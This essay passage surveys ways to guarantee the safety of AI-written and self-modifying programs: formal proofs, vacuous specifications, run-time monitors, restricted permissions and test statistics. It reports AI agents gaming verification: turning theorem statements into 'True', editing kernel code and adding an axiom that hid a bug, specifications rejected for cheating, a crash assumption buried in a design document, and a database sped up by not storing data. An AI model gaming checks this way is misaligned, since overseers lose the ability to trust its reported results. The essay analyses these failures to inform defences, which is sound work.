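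3. The invariant survives each round: if 0 ≤ i, then 0 ≤ i + 1.

The system attaches a proof of each statement, and the checker compares every step with a short list of permitted rules of deduction. If somebody changes `i < n` to `i <= n` in the program, the second statement becomes "if 0 ≤ i and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n". This is false when i equals n, so it has no valid proof and the checker rejects the program.

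Finding an invariant can take insight, but checking the finished proof is mechanical. Proof-carrying code therefore moves the difficult work from the checker to the author, who can also choose a program that is easy to prove safe. Sound checking still rejects infinitely many safe programs. This matters less when an AI system writes the code, because a system that cannot prove its first version safe can try another. The Gödel machine also rewrites its own code only after finding a proof, but the proof must show that the rewrite is beneficial.

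### What hand-written proofs cost

For larger programs, people have usually found that proofs take too much work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues published in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof, about 200,000 lines long, establishes that everything the C code does is allowed by a more abstract description of the kernel. The work took about 20 person-years, with roughly 11 spent on the proof itself and most of the rest on tools and methods. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct.

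Another landmark is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine-level code it produces preserves the source program's behaviour. Its first verified version took about three person-years of work over five years (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *CompCert4Lean*, 2026).

These proofs cover programs whose code stays fixed while they run. Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg showed in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007) that programs that change their own code can also be verified. They treated instructions as ordinary data in memory. Each block of code has a condition describing the data and instructions that must be in memory when the block starts, and a proof shows that every block leaves memory satisfying the next block's condition. They used the method to verify a boot loader, which copies code into memory and then runs it, and programs that generate new code as they run.

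A proof can therefore cover a program whose code changes. In these examples, however, the people writing the proof knew which changes the program could make. If an AI system may later write code that nobody has foreseen, a proof can instead cover the part of the system that installs new code, for example by showing that it installs only programs whose own proofs have passed the checker.

### Proofs written by AI systems

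*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that verified software has remained rare more because people had to write proofs by hand than because of any limit of the theory. AI systems have now removed much of that obstacle. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that repeatedly runs the checker for the programming language Dafny and repairs whatever the checker rejects. The system verified 725 (92.7%) of the 782 small verification tasks in DafnyBench.

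Whole projects are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 multi-file projects. The agents received the interfaces and formal specifications, and had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, finished 27 projects. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues counted only complete projects because the code may violate any specification left unproved. For ten projects, no agent could prove every specification, even when given the code. The agents used models from mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

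Some agents replaced an algorithm that was difficult to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. Unlike ordinary tests, a proof requirement thus favours code that is easy to analyse, but it can also favour code that is too slow to use. *P³* (2026) notes that on benchmarks without limits on running time, agents sometimes satisfy the specification with exponential-time programs.

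With more time and human direction, AI agents have verified much larger programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel not designed for verification. Wang and colleagues used agents to translate CompCert and its proofs from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean.

| Project | What the proof covers | Size of the proof | Time | Who wrote the proof |
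|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years, including tools | People |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, with several user programs | about 1.6 million lines | 102 days, including the framework | AI agents that two researchers directed |
| CompCert in Lean (2026) | A compiler from C to x86-64 assembly | 4,908 separate proof obligations | about six weeks | AI agents that one expert directed |

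The times are not directly comparable, because the CompCert agents had a complete human-written original to follow, and the xv6 researchers worked out the main approach and many of the abstractions themselves. Their prompts totalled about three times the length of their paper. On some tasks, an agent worked unproductively for days until the researchers discarded the result and stated the goal more precisely.

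When a system keeps changing, the effort of repairing a proof matters as much as the effort of writing it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove their theorem about the compiled kernel, so any change to the source can alter instructions and addresses throughout. Each time they recompiled, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

Wang and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra improve their Lean compiler for 24 hours of active work. It produced 106 variants that passed the full set of proofs. Compiled with the best one, 29 small test programs ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert, and the theorem that compilation preserves behaviour still held. This is close to what the shop's owners want from a series of updates, which is for the system to improve the program without being able to relax the specification. But the compiler's specification was unusually clear, because a compiler's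 task is to preserve the meaning of whatever program it receives.

### Whether the specification says what the owners meant

A proof guarantees only the exact statement it proves, which may be weaker than anyone intended. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, so a sound checker will accept it, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

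Vempaty and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method of generating verified code. On one benchmark, Dafny's checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones made no formal claim about their results. For those programs, the checker had confirmed more basic facts, such as that the program stops. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification, though the researchers point out that a claim without such a reference can still be meaningful. In a stricter system of their own, every proof had to refer to such a specification, but between 11% and 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on two benchmarks.

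The mistake can also enter during translation. When Wang and colleagues audited the first Lean version of CompCert, they found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to "True", which is trivially provable. The code had compiled without errors. Similarly, a theorem about xv6 that was meant to show that files survive a crash assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

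Even a true and useful property may not be enough on its own. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that leaves all data unchanged would satisfy the same property without compressing anything. In Lorica's similar example from ordinary testing, an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests.

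Owners can look for such gaps. Vempaty and colleagues describe one method, which is to turn the specification into an executable test and check whether it accepts any wrong answers. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification contradicts itself, which exposed several errors in their benchmark. That method cannot detect a specification that is consistent but too weak. Keeping the final theorem short also helps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich concentrate on reading theirs, which describes what may appear on the console for a given input. They do not have to trust the specifications of individual kernel functions, because an error in one of them would make the proof of the final theorem fail.

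### The machine and the proof checker

A proof about a program also relies on a model of the machine that runs it. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor. In the model, one processor core could restore access to a page of memory after another core had removed it. They found the error because they could not complete a proof, but a proof may still succeed when the model leaves out a real behaviour. They therefore checked that their model allowed every result they observed on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Such tests can miss rare effects. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in a neighbouring row, and a theorem that assumes reliable memory does not cover this.

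The proof checker can contain errors too. In two reports in August 2026, Lean's developers explained faults in its *kernel*, the small program that checks every proof step. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which was to include four additional kernels so that users can check the same proof several times. Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision and proved it consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm. That proof still depends on the official kernel, which checked it, and on the consistency of set theory. Errors in the compiler could also affect the new kernel, so the developers made a version in another programming language. One compiler error is unlikely to make both versions accept an invalid proof.

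A checker also has to prevent an author from changing what has to be proved. One xv6 agent, unable to prove that a function was correct, altered the kernel's code and added a new axiom that concealed a bug it had not noticed. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the grader rejected 14% of the strongest agent's remaining specifications for cheating. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) concludes that AI-generated Lean code provides important evidence, but that readers need to run some tests on it first. The shop therefore needs to keep the specification, the list of axioms and the checker where the AI system cannot edit them.

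### The dispute over provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only route to controllable general AI. They want AI systems to search for programs and proofs, while people rely only on the specification and a simple checker. Their main reason is that no adversary, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. For example, a superintelligence cannot find an input that makes a program reveal a key if no such input exists.

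David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces evidence that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The evidence may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm cannot occur.

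In reply to such proposals, Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the symbols to that world. He wrote that nobody has a model of human biology detailed enough to support a strong guarantee against the dangers that concern people most, such as a system that helps to create a new disease. Nor could anyone measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use such a model. He also doubted that AI would ease these problems before the dangerous systems arrived.

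Supporters can answer that a world model does not have to be complete. Engineers design a bridge for the heaviest load it might carry without predicting which lorries will cross it. Similarly, a world model can allow for more outcomes than will ever occur, and owners can restrict a system to actions whose effects they understand. This is a good answer for a machine in a controlled setting, but a much weaker one for a system that advises millions of people, because a model broad enough to include everything they might do would rule out almost any advice.

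The results from 2026 support each side on a different point. Dickson's doubt about timing now looks weak for software, since agents do in weeks or months what used to take years. But these proofs cover only what happens inside the computer. The theorem about xv6 concerns bytes on a console, and the model of the processor still needed correction. None of the proofs covers the behaviour of a large neural network, and Scrivens's proved bounds apply only to small ones. The shop's folder rule is a good candidate for proof because it concerns only files and commands. A rule against harming customers would need the kind of world model whose feasibility Dickson disputes.

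### Stopping a program before it breaks the rule

Owners can also let an unproved program run and intervene if it attempts a forbidden action. A *run-time monitor* checks each action just before it happens. Undecidability is no obstacle, because the monitor does not have to predict whether the program will ever attempt the action. The Goldbach program could run under a monitor for years, and if it ever found a counterexample, the monitor would block the deletion.

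Hamlen and colleagues build on four conditions that a requirement must meet for a monitor to enforce it. They assume a test that gives every run, or part of a run, a pass or a fail:

- A program complies exactly when all its runs pass.
- If a run passes, every earlier part of it passes too.
- If a run fails, some finite beginning of it already fails.
- A procedure can always decide whether a finite beginning passes.

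They prove that a checker can confirm violations of exactly those requirements that meet all four. The folder rule is one of these requirements, but confidentiality and response, as Pérez-Acle defines them, are not.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor also needs a permitted way to intervene. Suppose a payment program must never stop between charging a customer and recording the order. If the program tries to do something forbidden between those steps, stopping it would also break the rule. The monitor would have to record the order itself.

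Liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, are hard to monitor because no finite record can show a violation. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where it must act. If it stops a slow routine that is supposed to write a summary, the routine will never write it. Owners can set a deadline and have the monitor start a simpler backup routine when time runs out. The guarantee then depends on a proof that the backup finishes.

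Confidentiality is difficult for another reason. Whether a report reveals a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different, and a monitor sees only the current run. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a folder containing a file whose existence must stay secret. A program complies if it behaves as it would without the file, and no monitor can enforce that by watching events. But the owners can rewrite the program so that every listing of the folder omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and doesn't change its behaviour if it would have ignored the file anyway.

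This kind of *program rewriting* has two requirements. The rewritten version R(M) of a program M must always comply, and it must be equivalent to M if M already complied. The rewriter doesn't need to determine whether M complied. The shop could protect a password in its logs in the same way, by removing it before the routine reads them. This also prevents the routine from revealing the password through its running time.

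A monitor has to stop a program before it does harm, so it must predict the program's behaviour at least one step ahead. Hamlen and colleagues describe a rewritten program that, before each step, simulates that step for every symbol the program might read and stops if any of them would lead to a forbidden action. An alarm that reads the record of completed deletions would detect the same violation one step later, after the customer database had been deleted. Backups can make a deletion reversible, but they cannot reverse the publication of a password.

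A check made before a deletion can be out of date by the time the deletion happens. If the monitor confirms that a path lies inside the log folder and the deletion follows a millisecond later, another program may have replaced part of the path with a link to the database in between. The check and the deletion must therefore form one indivisible operation. The monitor must also intervene no later than the last step it controls. If the routine sends another computer an instruction to delete files at midnight, the monitor must intervene when the instruction is sent.

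Run-time checks slow a program down and may interrupt it partway through its work. Hamlen and colleagues note that recovering from an interruption can be harder than rejecting the program in advance, because somebody may have to undo what the program has already done.

### Restricted permissions

The shop can avoid many of these problems by running the routine under an account that can delete files only in `/var/log/shop`. The operating system then blocks any other deletion the routine attempts. Instead of a proof about each routine, the owners need only one proof about the operating system, which covers every program running under such an account.

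Kaashoek and Zeldovich provide a guarantee of this kind for xv6. They added a sandbox that blocks six operations, including opening, linking and deleting files, for a program and any program it starts. Their theorem shows that an arbitrary unverified program in this sandbox cannot damage the kernel or change any file except those already open when it started. The program can still print anything on the console, including a convincing imitation of the system's own prompt, so the theorem does not cover the console's output until the computer restarts.

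*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) proposes a finer restriction for systems that do their work by taking actions. A program may compute anything, but it cannot act on the outside world itself. It can only submit a request, a finite piece of data naming an action, a target and some details. A separate component allows the request, denies it or refers it to somebody else, and records the decision before carrying out any allowed action. McCann proved in Rocq that the model contains no other way for a program to act.

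Rice's theorem does not apply to this component, because the component checks a single piece of data rather than a program. Like the judge that Melo and colleagues propose, it works only if no request amounts to "run this script".

The guarantee also depends on how the rules treat requests in combination. In McCann's example, an agent handles 200 refund requests a day, and a rule that allows every refund up to $100 would let it pay out $20,000 a day. To prevent this, the component has to keep a running total and apply a daily limit. Every refund within the limit could still go to the wrong customer. Permissions limit the damage a program can do, but if owners give a system enough power to be useful, they have to either accept some possible damage or prove more about the program.

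### How much a clean test record shows

When owners have no proof and cannot restrict the program further, they can run it many times and count failures. Suppose each run fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The owners can then look for the largest p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

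By the *rule of three*, after n clean runs the owners can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at one run a night | Time for one-minute tests on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
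| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months | 1 minute |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years | 3 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8,200 years | 2 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8.2 million years | 5.7 years |

Very low failure rates matter when many people use the same program. If a million shops run the routine every night, a rate of one in a million means losing about one customer database a night. A single failure during testing raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

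The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real ones. Three million runs dated 1 March provide no evidence about how the program behaves on 29 February. Test runs also provide little evidence about how a program will behave in real use if it can tell when it is being tested, or if an attacker chooses its inputs. A proof that covers every input avoids these gaps but still has the limitations described above.

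The main difficulty with a system that rewrites its own code is that a count of clean runs applies to only one version. Ten years of clean runs guarantee nothing about the program that replaces it tomorrow, since one changed character can change what the program deletes. If a routine changes every night, each version has run only once when the next one replaces it. With n equal to 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate.

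The owners can test each new version on copies of the disk before using it, but every version then needs 3,000 runs without a failure to bring the upper limit on its failure rate down to one in 1,000. They could instead treat the versions as samples from one process and count how many fail. After 1,000 versions without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of versions that fail, provided that the process stays the same. The process changes if the system also rewrites the part that writes its updates.

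If someone proves that an update leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged, the old record remains valid. For example, if an update provably changes only the wording of the summary, the old version's clean runs still count as evidence that the program follows the folder rule.
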